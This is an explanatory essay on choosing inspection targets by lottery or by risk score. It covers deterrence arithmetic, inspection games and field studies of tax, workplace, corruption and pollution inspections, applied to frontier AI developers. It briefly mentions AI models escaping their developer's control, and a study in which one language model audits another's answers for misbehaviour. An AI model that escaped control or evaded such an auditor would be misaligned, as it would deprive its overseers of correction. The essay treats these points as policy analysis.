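# Random selection of inspection targets and how well it resists gaming, with AI developers as the case

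## What it means to choose inspection targets at random

Random selection of inspection targets means using chance to decide which firms, sites or records an inspector examines. An authority that cannot inspect every target, as in tax auditing, ticket checks on trains, pollution control and the verification of arms treaties, needs a selection rule, meaning a procedure for deciding where its inspectors go. It could send them where it expects the most harm, work down a rota, or draw lots. Firms can study whichever rule it adopts, and some may game it by changing their behaviour to suit the rule without complying more overall, for instance by tidying only the files that inspectors usually request.

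Frontier developers, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are among the newer candidates for inspection. The FRONTIER Act, a 2026 bill in the US House of Representatives, would cover any firm that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The case for inspecting these firms is that their models could help someone build a weapon or mount a cyberattack, or could escape their developer's control. It is also that much of the evidence is confidential and that, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), other industries have a patchy record of assessing themselves.

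Suppose, for the sake of arithmetic, that a regulator oversees twelve such developers and can afford three inspections a year.

### What chance can decide

A regulator can choose at random which developers to inspect, when to visit them, and what to examine once inside. For example, it might draw three developers out of twelve, pick the week of each visit by lot, and have its inspectors randomly select which training runs, access records or safety-test logs to open. A regulator that visits all twelve developers every year can still randomize the weeks and the records.

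In statistics, a draw is random only if every unit has a known, positive chance of selection. *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, SAS's manual for a sampling program, defines probability sampling this way. An official who picks names on a whim is not drawing at random in this sense, because nobody can state the odds. Known odds also let an auditor generalize from the sample to the rest. Brundage and colleagues describe a moderate grade of AI audit that lasts several months and cannot detect problems in unsampled systems, because the auditors assume that the sampled areas are representative. That assumption has some support if the sample was drawn at random, but none if the company helped to choose it.

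In a uniform draw of three from twelve developers, each developer has a 3 in 12 chance of being inspected. A stratified draw first sorts the developers into groups and then draws from each group. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would put developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years into a top tier. If four of the twelve were in that tier, the regulator could draw two of them and one of the other eight. Each top-tier developer would then have a 1 in 2 chance of being inspected, and each of the others a 1 in 8 chance.

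A weighted draw, or weighted lottery, gives each target its own probability of selection, for instance in proportion to the computing power it used last year. Proportional weights cause problems when there are few targets. If the regulator plans three inspections, a developer that uses 40 per cent of the industry's computing power would be due 1.2 of them. Its inspection would then be certain, so the regulator would have to cap its probability below one to keep the selection random.

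Random draws also differ in how soon an inspected target can be drawn again. A draw with replacement keeps the target in the pool for the next draw, while a draw without replacement removes it until all the others have been inspected. With twelve developers and three inspections a year, drawing without replacement produces a four-year rota in random order, so a developer inspected in the first year will not be inspected again for at least the next three years.

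A company's auditor faces the same choice between drawing afresh each time and setting aside what has already been checked. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an audit in which the auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls (the internal safeguards that the rules require) and spots a deficiency in a checked control with probability 0.8. One audit catches a given deficient control with probability 8/20 × 0.8 = 0.32. Three yearly audits, each with a fresh draw, catch it with probability 1 − 0.68³, or about 0.69. If the auditor instead set aside the controls already checked, three audits would cover all 20 with four checks to spare, raising the probability to about 0.83. That gain depends on the deficiency staying in the same control, and a company that knew which eight controls had been set aside could neglect those.

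Whether an inspection is random is a separate question from whether the developer knows the date in advance. Brundage and colleagues reserve unannounced inspections, and short-notice visits to physical facilities, for the highest of their four grades of AI audit, which they consider infeasible today. An unannounced visit can still be predictable if inspectors always arrive twelve months after their last visit. A regulator can publish that each developer faces a 25 per cent chance of a visit each year without revealing which developers it will visit or in which weeks.

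### How often is often enough

A standard way to set the rate is to compare what a firm gains by breaking a rule with what it can expect to lose. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, trace the idea to a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker, who treated the decision to offend as a calculation of gain against the probability of detection and the severity of punishment. Write p for the inspection probability, the chance that the regulator inspects a given firm in a given period. Write d for the detection probability, the chance that an inspection finds a violation that exists. With F for the penalty and g for the gain from violating, the deterrence condition is

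p · d · F ≥ g

Suppose each of twelve developers would save $2m by skipping a required safety test. If inspectors find such a violation 80 per cent of the time and the penalty is $10m, a violator who is inspected faces an expected penalty of $8m. The regulator therefore needs an inspection probability of 2/8, or 0.25, to offset the saving, which it gets by inspecting three of the twelve developers at random. If the budget allows only two inspections, the expected penalty for violating falls from $2m to $1.33m, and each developer can expect to gain $0.67m by violating. The regulator would have to raise the penalty to $15m to offset the saving again.

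The condition depends only on the probability of inspection multiplied by the probability that an inspection detects a violation. A shallow check of every developer that finds one violation in five therefore deters as well as a thorough check of a quarter of them that finds four in five. Similarly, Kolokoltsov and Yang (2015) note in *Inspection games in a mean field setting* that their detection function can represent either imperfect inspection of everyone or perfect inspection of a randomly chosen share.

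A regulator can therefore overestimate d. Suppose that inspectors find 80 per cent of the violations in the controls they open, but open only 8 controls out of 20. The effective detection probability for a violation in any one control is then 0.32, and the required inspection probability rises from 0.25 to 0.625, or seven to eight inspections a year among the twelve developers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that better detection and better-aimed checks are more useful than extra auditors. This argument rests on cost, since doubling p and doubling d have the same effect in the formula, but automated checks can raise d very cheaply. The gain from raising d is limited, however. Once d is 0.8, perfect detection would reduce the required inspection probability only from 0.25 to 0.20.

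Since p cannot exceed one, no amount of inspection deters a firm whose gain is larger than d times F. In the example, any penalty below $2.5m is too small. The example's $2m gain may be a low estimate for a frontier developer if cutting corners lets it launch a product earlier. For a gain of $100m, the penalty would need to be $125m even if inspection were certain.

The required probability depends on whether a caught violator keeps the gain. The condition above assumes the violator keeps the $2m and pays only the fine. In the version in *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013), the violator also loses the gain, so the stake is $12m instead of $10m and the required probability falls to about 0.21.

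### The inspection game

So far the regulator's inspection rate has been fixed, and firms have responded to it. But a regulator has costs of its own and would rather not spend an inspection on a firm that is complying. When both sides adjust to each other, the problem becomes an inspection game, a mathematical model in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party follows certain rules and that party may have an interest in breaking them.

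Suppose an inspection costs the regulator $0.4m and catching a violation is worth $5m to it, perhaps because the catch prevents harm. The cost is realistic for a light audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at the lowest of their four grades costs $300,000 to $600,000. The developer chooses whether to violate the rules and the regulator chooses whether to inspect, each before seeing the other's choice. The expected payoffs, in millions of dollars relative to a baseline of zero for an uninspected firm, are as follows.

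| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer violates | developer −6.0, regulator +3.6 | developer +2.0, regulator 0 |
| Developer complies | developer 0, regulator −0.4 | developer 0, regulator 0 |

The −6.0 is the $2m gain minus the expected penalty of $8m. The +3.6 is the expected value of a catch (a 0.8 chance of $5m) minus the cost of inspecting.

In the top right cell, the developer violates and the regulator does not inspect, so the regulator would do better by inspecting. Once it inspects, the developer does better by complying. Once the developer complies, inspecting wastes $0.4m, so the regulator stops. Without inspections, the developer does better by violating again. In every cell, one player could gain by switching alone, so the game has no Nash equilibrium in fixed choices.

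An equilibrium does exist if both players randomise, and each player's odds follow from the other's indifference. The developer is willing to mix only if violating and complying pay the same. Complying pays zero and violating pays g − p · d · F, so

p = g / (d · F) = 2 / (0.8 × 10) = 0.25

which is the deterrence condition with an equals sign. The regulator is willing to mix only if inspecting and staying home pay the same. Let q be the probability that the developer violates, c the cost of an inspection and B the value of a catch. Inspecting then pays q · d · B − c on average and staying home pays zero, so

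q = c / (d · B) = 0.4 / (0.8 × 5) = 0.10

Developers violate 10 per cent of the time. Some violations persist because the regulator weighs every inspection against its cost. If firms never violated, inspections would bring in nothing, the regulator would stop making them, and violation would become profitable. Over a hundred firm-years, the regulator makes 25 inspections at a total cost of $10m. Firms violate in ten of those firm-years, and on average inspectors catch two of the violations and miss the other eight. The two they catch are worth $10m to the regulator, which equals the cost of the inspections.

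The violation rate depends on the regulator's cost and benefit but not on the penalty. Doubling the penalty to $20m halves the equilibrium inspection rate to 0.125, but firms still violate 10 per cent of the time, and one violator in ten is caught instead of two. Kolokoltsov and colleagues credit this result to Tsebelis, who applied the game to criminal justice. The result holds only if the regulator is free to cut its inspections when penalties rise and its reward for a catch does not grow with the fine. It does not apply to a regulator that has a fixed quota of inspections or can commit in advance to a rate just above 0.25.

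In this model, the violation rate does depend on the price of an inspection. In a $0.4m audit, inspectors accept most of what the company says without checking it, so a detection probability of 0.8 is generous. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the next grade of audit costs $1m or more. At $1m, with d and B unchanged, the equilibrium violation rate would be 25 per cent.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) tests the inspection game against ticket checks on Munich's public transport. The operator keeps the fines, so in the model the rate of fare-dodging equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, and a higher fine does reduce it. The model also predicts that the chance of a check times the fine equals the fare, and that the fines just cover the cost of the inspectors. The Munich figures roughly fitted the first of these predictions but not the second. In 1997 the city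 treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests that habitual dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could start work, and that the inspectors took too little account of differences in when and how often people travel. The checks were less random than the model required, although they were frequent enough on paper.

Players who learn by trial and error may not reach the equilibrium either. Agarwal and colleagues use the same structure to train language models, with one model answering questions and a second deciding whether to audit the answers. In their equilibrium, the auditor's rewards also determine how often the first model misbehaves. They point out that this equilibrium is not in general stable for systems that adjust gradually, so they change the rewards during training.

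### Where the model came from

Inspection games began in arms control. In the early 1960s the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of how to verify treaties. Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), a RAND Corporation memorandum, models an inspector who may examine a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons-related goods coming off an assembly line or tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. *Inspection games*, by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), recounts how later authors applied the approach to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

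Unlike the one-off game above, Dresher's game unfolds over time. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) states its assumptions. The inspector spreads a limited number of inspections over a larger number of periods. The other side can count the inspections and violates at most once. An inspection in the same period as the violation always finds it and ends the game, while an inspection in any other period finds nothing.

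When an inspector can make only one visit in four quarters, and the penalty for a violation equals the gain from an undetected one, von Stengel's formulas give a 1/5 probability of visiting in the first quarter. If the inspector has not yet visited, the probability rises to 1/4 in the second quarter and 1/3 in the third. Even against this best possible schedule, the violator's expected payoff is 0.6 of the gain. Much of the problem is that the violator can count visits and knows that, after the only one, it is safe to violate in the remaining quarters.

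Some of these assumptions fit AI developers poorly. A developer can count visits, but skipped tests and altered safeguards may leave traces in logs. An inspector who arrives a quarter late can still find them, which makes Dresher's inspector weaker than a real one. The assumption that detection is certain has the opposite effect. Dresher also noted that the inspected party may tamper with the pool from which the inspector samples, a problem the payoff table leaves out. An AI developer usually keeps the logs that an auditor would sample, and even a random sample of incomplete logs will miss whatever the developer left out.

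## The case for random selection

A regulator that picks inspection targets at random does not have to know which of them are dangerous. It needs only a complete list of them and a source of randomness. Supporters add that random selection treats firms alike, means no firm can be sure of escaping inspection, and lets the regulator measure how common violations are.

### A list instead of a risk score

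Risk-based targeting depends on the quality of the score or judgement behind it. To build a score, a regulator needs records of past violations and facts about each firm that tend to correlate with violations. A regulator of AI developers would start with almost none of this data, whereas a tax authority has millions of returns.

Much of the evidence that would go into a score is confidential and, as Brundage and colleagues point out, needs an expert to interpret it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports that outsiders often cannot tell whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will manage their models' risks. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* explains that audit results are hard to compare because developers view risks differently and have no standard measures of them. A new law would not fix this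 at once. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, examined OpenAI's proposed framework for regulation and concluded that most of what would make it work, including measurement methods and threshold definitions, does not exist yet.

Selecting targets by risk score could work worse than selecting them at random. If the score rates developers with polished safety documents as lower risk, inspectors will overlook a firm whose documents are good but whose testing is poor. A uniform draw avoids this bias because every developer is equally likely to be inspected. But it also ignores whatever the score would have got right, so the case for random selection weakens as the regulator learns more about the industry.

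A lottery still requires some judgement about risk, because someone has to decide who goes on the list. The FRONTIER Act's computing threshold is in effect a risk score with two values. In a uniform draw, a developer just above the threshold would have the same chance of inspection as one that used a hundred times as much computing power, while a developer just below it would have no chance.

The list may also be incomplete, and a firm missing from it has no chance of being selected, however carefully the regulator runs the draw. The advocacy group ARI (2026) counts three US states that have enacted laws on frontier developers' safety frameworks. Even with a legal definition of a frontier developer, a regulator still has to find out which firms meet it, and a firm knows it has begun a very large training run before anyone outside does. An international agreement would face the same difficulty.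 *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) predicts that such an agreement would require organisations with a significant risk of doing prohibited research to declare themselves. However, the organisations with the most to hide would have the strongest reason not to declare themselves.

China has a much longer list. China Daily reports that more than 700 generative AI products have completed its filing process, which is plenty to sample from. But according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, the duty to file applies to services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, so the register may omit a powerful model that a company uses only for its own research. The Chinese regulator does not seem to assume that everyone has registered. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content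 production* (2026) reports that the regulator announced a four-month campaign to check, among other things, whether large models comply with the registration rules. The list also counts products, so a uniform draw from it would reach a company with twenty products far more often than a company with one.

### No firm sure of escaping a visit

If a regulator chooses inspection targets by a fixed rule, firms that know the rule can work out which of them the regulator will not visit. This argument for random selection assumes that firms learn the rule, either because the regulator publishes it or because they watch where inspectors go, and that each firm responds to its own chance of inspection rather than the industry average.

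In the earlier example, three random inspections a year deter all twelve developers, because the expected penalty for each is just enough to offset the $2m gain from skipping a safety test. If the regulator instead uses those inspections on the three largest developers, each of them faces an expected penalty of $8m, four times what is needed to deter it. The other nine face no penalty and each gain $2m by skipping the test.

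This result depends on the budget. With only two inspections, a uniform draw no longer deters any of the twelve developers. Visiting the same two every year would at least deter those two. The regulator would do better to hold its draw among eight named developers, each of which would then have a 1 in 4 chance of inspection, and give up on deterring the other four. Real firms differ in what they gain from a violation, so even a thinly spread lottery would deter those with the least to gain, although it can be spread so thinly that it deters hardly anyone.

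Agencies that choose most inspection targets by risk sometimes choose a few at random. A speaker in Canadian parliamentary proceedings recorded by openparliament.ca recommended adding random inspections to risk-based ones because "you don't always want the same people to know you're coming". In England, East Devon District Council assesses all commercial premises by risk, but its *Principles of enforcement* also provides for "a small element of random inspection". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the possibility of a spot check could encourage AI developers to maintain good practices continuously.

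The case for random selection supports both weighted and uniform lotteries, provided that every firm's chance of inspection is high enough to matter.

### Measuring how many firms break the rules

Inspectors who follow complaints or risk scores see an unrepresentative set of firms. If they find violations at 40 per cent of the firms they visit, the rate across the industry could be 40 per cent or 4 per cent. A random sample lets them estimate that rate. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that inspections of randomly picked sites were "giving us a baseline of compliance", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca (2013).

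Suppose an industry has 200 firms. The regulator draws 40 of them at random, and inspectors find violations at 10. The estimated violation rate is 10/40, or 25 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 40) × √(160 / 199) ≈ 0.12

The last factor narrows the margin because the sample already includes a fifth of the industry. The true rate of violation therefore probably lies between 13 and 37 per cent, or 26 to 74 firms. This range is wide, but it is enough to reject claims that violations are rare or that most firms commit them.

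The method works poorly for an industry of five. If a regulator draws two of five developers and finds one of them in violation, the number of violators among the five could be one, two, three or four. The regulator would get this result 40 per cent of the time if the true number were one or four, and 60 per cent if it were two or three, so the draw barely helps to tell a violation rate of 20 per cent from one of 80 per cent. Finding both developers clean would also be weak evidence, since that would happen 30 per cent of the time even if two of the five were in violation. The regulator could inspect all five, but then it would have a full count and wouldn't need an estimate. It could also pool the draws of several years, but developers' models and practices change so quickly that the pooled rate might not describe any of those years.

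Sampling is more useful inside a developer, where there are many more things to draw from. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes auditing how well people understand the work from automated AI research. If a quarter of the contributions would fail such an audit, auditing 17 at random gives a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 0.99). The number needed rises quickly as failures become rarer. With a failure rate of 5 per cent, 17 audits would catch one only 58 per cent of the time, and reaching 99 per cent would take 90 audits.

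These figures hold only if failures are independent and targets are drawn at random. Failures may not be independent, since one careless team could cause most of them. The proposal also gives auditors considerable discretion over what to examine, for instance by importance or novelty. Auditors with good judgement might catch more failures that way, but the 99 per cent figure would no longer apply.

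A random sample can also test a targeting score. Suppose a score marks 50 of the 200 firms as risky, and inspectors visit 40 of those and find 16 in violation, or 40 per cent. The regulator needs a random sample to tell whether that is better than choosing firms at random. If the sample puts the violation rate for the whole industry at 25 per cent, the score probably helps.

A fairer test would compare marked and unmarked firms within the random sample, but the groups would be small. A random sample of 40 would contain about 10 marked firms and 30 unmarked. If inspectors found 4 violators among the marked firms and 6 among the unmarked, the rates would be 40 and 20 per cent, but the margin of error on the 20-point difference would be about 30 points. A regulator needs a larger random sample to check its score this way than to estimate the overall rate.

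European food regulators use both random and targeted sampling. The EU-coordinated programme for pesticide residues tests random samples of commonly eaten foods, while national programmes also consider factors such as past non-compliance when choosing what to test (Food Safety Magazine, *EFSA Report*, 2025). *The 2024 European Union report on pesticide residues in food* (Medina Pastor, Carrasco Cabrera and colleagues, 2026) puts the 2024 non-compliance rate at 1.2 per cent in the coordinated programme, 1.8 per cent in the national ones and 3.6 per cent in the increased checks on imports. Targeting seems to find violations at a higher rate, but the programmes test different foods, which may explain some of the difference.

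### The US tax authority's random audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used random audits to measure compliance for more than two decades, through its National Research Program, which began with individual returns for tax year 2001. The previous detailed study dated from the late 1980s. *Tax Administration*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted that the IRS's information was therefore out of date by the early 2000s.

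In the programme's traditional design, described in GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), the IRS groups returns by features such as reported income, self-employment and claims for tax credits, then selects returns at random from each group. Examiners check each selected return almost line by line, whereas ordinary audits concentrate on particular issues. The agency uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time, and to update the models it uses to choose its other audits. According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), the IRS fits its main risk score only to the random audits.

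The programme estimated that taxpayers failed to pay $496 billion a year on time for 2014 to 2016, about 15 per cent of what they owed. The IRS published that estimate in October 2022, six years after the last year it covers, because auditors first had to select and complete the audits and validate the data. If an AI regulator took that long, its findings would describe models that developers had long since replaced.

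A random draw removes bias in the choice of returns, but examiners can still miss things in the returns they open. The IRS's random audits implied that individuals underreported $145 billion in tax a year. The IRS then estimated what its examiners had missed by comparing their results with those of a hypothetical best examiner, and raised the figure to $278 billion. GAO reports that IRS officials do not know whether this adjustment is too high or too low. In an IRS pilot, two groups of examiners separately reviewed returns with more than $30 million in income and generally identified different potential problems. The detection probability in the deterrence condition is therefore well below one and poorly known. The same would be true of AI audits, and probably more so while inspectors are still learning what a violation looks like.

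The sample has shrunk from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to between 12,500 and 14,200 a year from 2006 to 2015, and to 3,400 for 2016. The IRS attributes the cut for 2016 to declining resources. IRS (2007) had announced samples of around 13,000, with three years pooled at a time so that the agency could update its estimates annually. The agency now expects to audit about 4,000 returns a year, and since the 2019 tax year it has used AI models to help select them. Every return still has some chance of selection for one part of the new sample, which contains 1,500 returns. The other part, usually 2,500 returns, favours those for which the models predict a large change in the tax due. The smaller sample makes the overall estimate less certain and reveals less about particular groups. The programme used to include more than 2,500 returns a year claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit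 for low-paid workers, and now includes fewer than 500.

Random audits use examiners who could otherwise do audits that bring in more money. The IRS also has fewer examiners than it did, having lost thousands of auditors and other staff in the 2025 fiscal year, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*.

Henderson and colleagues estimated how much revenue is lost by choosing audits at random. They treated the programme's random audits for 2006 to 2014 as the whole population of taxpayers, and used different methods to select 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. Random selection recovered $12.7m over the period, while always selecting the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered $43.6m. The second method also led to fewer audits of honest taxpayers, since 36.5 per cent of its audits found less than $200 owing, compared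 with 53.1 per cent of the random ones.

The random draw was better at measurement. Averaged over 20 runs, its estimate of the mean underpayment was off by 1.5 per cent, compared with 16.4 per cent for the score-driven method. But with only 600 audits a year, the random estimates varied more from run to run than the score-driven ones, so a regulator that could run the draw only once might still have got an inaccurate estimate. A bigger random sample would reduce this error, whereas auditing more of the high-scoring returns would not reliably remove the score-driven method's bias. The score-driven method also relied partly on random selection, because it was trained on two initial years of random audits.

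### What the field experiments compare

People often cite three field studies to support random inspections. The studies give good evidence that inspections change behaviour, but none compares random selection with another way of choosing the same number of targets.

Between 1996 and 2006 California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, chose some of its inspection targets at random from dangerous industries. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not chosen. They matched each pair by industry and region and, where they had a choice, by number of employees. Levine (2012) reported in congressional testimony under the same title that annual injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injury claims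 by 26 per cent, relative to the uninspected workplaces. There was evidence that the decline lasted at least five years.

This finding depended on choosing workplaces at random. Inspectors often visit a workplace after a bad accident, and injury rates usually fall after a spike even without a visit, so a study of those visits could credit inspectors with a decline they didn't cause. The researchers also measured injuries using workers' compensation claims rather than employers' own injury logs. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order better record-keeping, which can make injuries appear to rise. An AI regulator that judged its inspections by the number of incidents developers reported could likewise mistake better reporting for an increase in incidents.

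The study found no significant effect on employment, payroll, sales or company survival. The sales result is weak reassurance, because the estimate was consistent with anything from an 8.4 per cent fall to an 8.8 per cent rise.

The study compared workplaces that were inspected with workplaces that were in the same draw but were not inspected. Any effect of the threat of inspection would have reached both groups, so the method does not measure it, as Levine acknowledged. Cal/OSHA also drew only from dangerous industries, so the result does not show how a lottery across all employers would perform. According to Arnold Ventures, a US philanthropy, the same three researchers later worked on a randomised trial of a federal programme that targets workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average. That trial also selected workplaces at random from a list that officials had drawn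 up by risk.

Brazil's federal government has used public lotteries to choose municipalities and audit how they spend federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent and made subsequent legal action 20 per cent more likely. The data run from 2006 to 2013 (J-PAL, *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*) and cover 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities (IDP, *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*), so almost 300 were repeat audits.

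The study was possible only because the government kept municipalities in the pool after their first audit. Its corruption measure comes from auditors' reports, so it compares municipalities on a second or later audit with municipalities on their first. As in California, the 8 per cent is the effect of having been through an audit. It does not include the effect of being exposed to the lottery, because both groups were exposed.

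Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, measured the effect of threatening an audit in an experiment on more than 600 village road projects in East and Central Java, Indonesia. Some villages learned in advance that the chance of a government audit had risen from 4 per cent to 100 per cent. Engineers then estimated what each road should have cost, and Olken compared their estimates with the villages' official accounts. Missing spending was about eight percentage points lower in the villages that expected an audit, which more than justified the cost of the audits. Encouraging villagers to monitor the projects themselves made little difference on average.

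Olken randomly chose which villages would expect an audit, but those villages were certain to be audited, not entered in a lottery. The experiment compares rare audits with certain ones and so, if anything, supports inspecting everyone. It also doesn't show how officials would respond to probabilities in between. If most village officials would have stopped stealing once the chance of an audit reached 25 per cent, a lottery could have achieved nearly the same result with a quarter of the audits. If they responded in proportion to the probability, it would have achieved only about two points of the eight-point reduction.

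To compare selection rules directly, a regulator would have to give two similar groups of firms the same number of inspections, choosing targets at random in one group and by score or judgement in the other. An experiment with pollution inspections in Gujarat, India, comes closer to this.

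## The case for choosing targets by risk

Even a well-run lottery sends many inspectors to firms that were never going to do much harm. Supporters of risk-based targeting regard those visits as largely wasted. They would send inspectors where officials, using a score or their own judgement, expect the most harm or the most violations.

Suppose that three of twelve AI developers would each cause $40m of expected harm in a year and the other nine $4m each, and that an inspection halves the harm at the developer it reaches. Three inspections drawn at random would prevent $19.5m of harm on average, while inspecting the three most dangerous developers would prevent $60m. Choosing by risk would still beat random selection if the regulator's risk score identified only one of the three dangerous developers, because the inspections would then prevent $24m. If the score missed all three, they would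 prevent $6m, less than a third of what random selection would.

This arithmetic assumes that developers change their behaviour only after a visit, so it leaves out any deterrent effect the lottery has on firms that inspectors never visit.

### Pollution inspections in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known evidence against random inspections, an experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The regulator roughly doubled its inspection rate for a randomly chosen half of 960 industrial plants, and had to assign the extra visits at random. For the other 480, officials continued to decide which plants to visit. In the year before the study, plants received about 1.2 inspections on average, and around 40 per cent received fewer than the rules prescribed (*Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory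 Discretion"*, 2018).

The extra inspections raised compliance only slightly, and the supplement's estimate of the rise was statistically significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level. The researchers' summary, Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, explains that some plants that would have been just over the legal limit moved to just under it, but pollution did not fall much elsewhere.

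The supplement rules out two alternative explanations for the results: leniency towards the plants with extra visits, and uneven dropout from the study. The officials who decided on punishments did not know which group each inspection report came from, and they responded to similar findings in similar ways. About 18 per cent of plants did not complete the final survey, mostly because they had closed, but the rate was similar in both groups.

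The researchers attribute the result to the random visits going to the wrong plants. The regulator punished only extreme polluters, sometimes by shutting them down, and it was already visiting most of those plants often. The extra visits found many more plants above one or two times the legal limit, but no additional plants above five or ten times the limit. According to the summary, the regulator would not have penalised an average plant even with daily inspections. In the deterrence condition, the penalty F was close to zero for most of the plants the random visits reached, and a higher inspection probability cannot make up for that.

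The experiment added random visits to the regulator's usual ones, so it could not directly compare a random system with a discretionary one. To make that comparison, Duflo and colleagues built a model in which the regulator receives a rough signal of each plant's pollution and aims its visits to reduce pollution as much as possible, and they used the experiment to estimate the model's key quantities. The regulator concentrated its inspections on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which might receive ten a year, while half of the plants received fewer than one. In simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

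That ratio depends on the model and on how Gujarat punished polluters. If the regulator had imposed smaller fines on every plant over the limit, random visits would probably have done better, because ordinary violators would have had reason to fear a visit. The researchers recommend milder, more certain penalties.

They also found that the regulator's information about pollution was poor. Inspectors judged a plant's emissions for a whole year from a couple of spot checks of about thirty minutes each. Even so, officials apparently beat random selection by a wide margin, which suggests that a score does not need to be accurate to be useful. But they could learn from earlier visits, and a plant at ten times the legal limit is easier to identify than an AI developer that has quietly skipped a test.

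### Workplace inspections in the United States

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners oversee about 8 million workplaces and can visit fewer than 1 per cent of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving regulatory targeting* (2024). From 1999 to 2014 the agency ran a programme that combined a risk score with a lottery. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), Johnson, Levine and Toffel used the lottery to find out how much better the targeting could have been.

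Each year, OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries. It put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary one. When a local office could not inspect every workplace on its list, software randomly chose which ones to inspect. The final sample in the online appendix by Johnson and colleagues contains 16,141 cases from the 2001 to 2010 lists, where each case is one workplace on one year's list.

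Being selected for inspection reduced serious injuries (those that kept someone off work) by about 4 per cent. Four years after the year of the list, inspectors from the programme had visited 78 per cent of the selected workplaces and 28 per cent of the others, so the effect of an actual inspection was larger. Allowing for this, the published study estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 per cent.

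The researchers then looked for the workplaces where inspections prevented the most injuries. Because workplaces had been selected for inspection at random, they could compare selected and unselected workplaces of the same kind. They used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches for combinations of characteristics associated with larger or smaller effects. To avoid mistaking luck for a pattern, they fitted the method to one part of the data and tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 250 different splits. A second model predicted how many injuries each workplace would have. They could then estimate how many injuries OSHA would have prevented by sending the same number of inspectors to the workplaces with the largest estimated effects, or to those with the most predicted injuries.

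OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as it did by inspecting the workplaces where the first model expected inspections to prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. Either approach would have been worth up to $850m over the decade.

Ranking firms by predicted harm can give a different order from ranking them by how much an inspection would reduce harm. Inspecting a very dangerous firm that ignores inspectors does less good than inspecting a moderately dangerous one that fixes whatever they find. The results of the two rankings differed only slightly for OSHA, which suggests that the choice between them mattered little there. That is useful to other regulators because harm is easier to predict than a firm's response to a visit.

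A simple rule would have achieved most of the gain from machine learning. Choosing the workplaces with the most past injuries would have prevented 1.9 times as many injuries as the actual programme, compared with 2.1 and 2.2 times for the two machine-learning rules, according to a passage from the study quoted by Conversable Economist. The blog describes the simple rule as a four-year average and suggests that it works because a single bad year is often bad luck. OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per worker, so part of the gain may also come from ranking them by number of injuries, which favours large workplaces, where there are more injuries to prevent.

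All these figures assume that uninspected workplaces would behave the same under a different selection rule. If they relaxed on learning that an inspection was unlikely, targeting would prevent fewer injuries than estimated. Johnson and colleagues tested this by comparing workplaces just above and just below the injury rates that put them on a list. Being just above the cutoff raised the chance of an inspection by about 30 percentage points. Yet among uninspected workplaces, those just above the cutoff had about as many injuries the next year as those just below it.

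This result is awkward for supporters of random selection, whose case rests partly on the threat of a visit. However, OSHA did not tell workplaces they were on a list until an inspector arrived unannounced, and the cut-off usually changed each year, so managers could hardly respond to the threat. The test at the cut-off for the primary list was also too imprecise to rule out a threat effect as large as the effect of being inspected. The study is therefore good evidence that better targeting helps when firms do not know whether they are likely to be inspected. AI developers would be more likely to know, since there are few of them and each could track where inspectors went.

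### Punishing violators in a known order

A regulator can also concentrate its effort by announcing whom it will deal with first. The criminologist Mark Kleiman argued that this can produce more compliance with less punishment.

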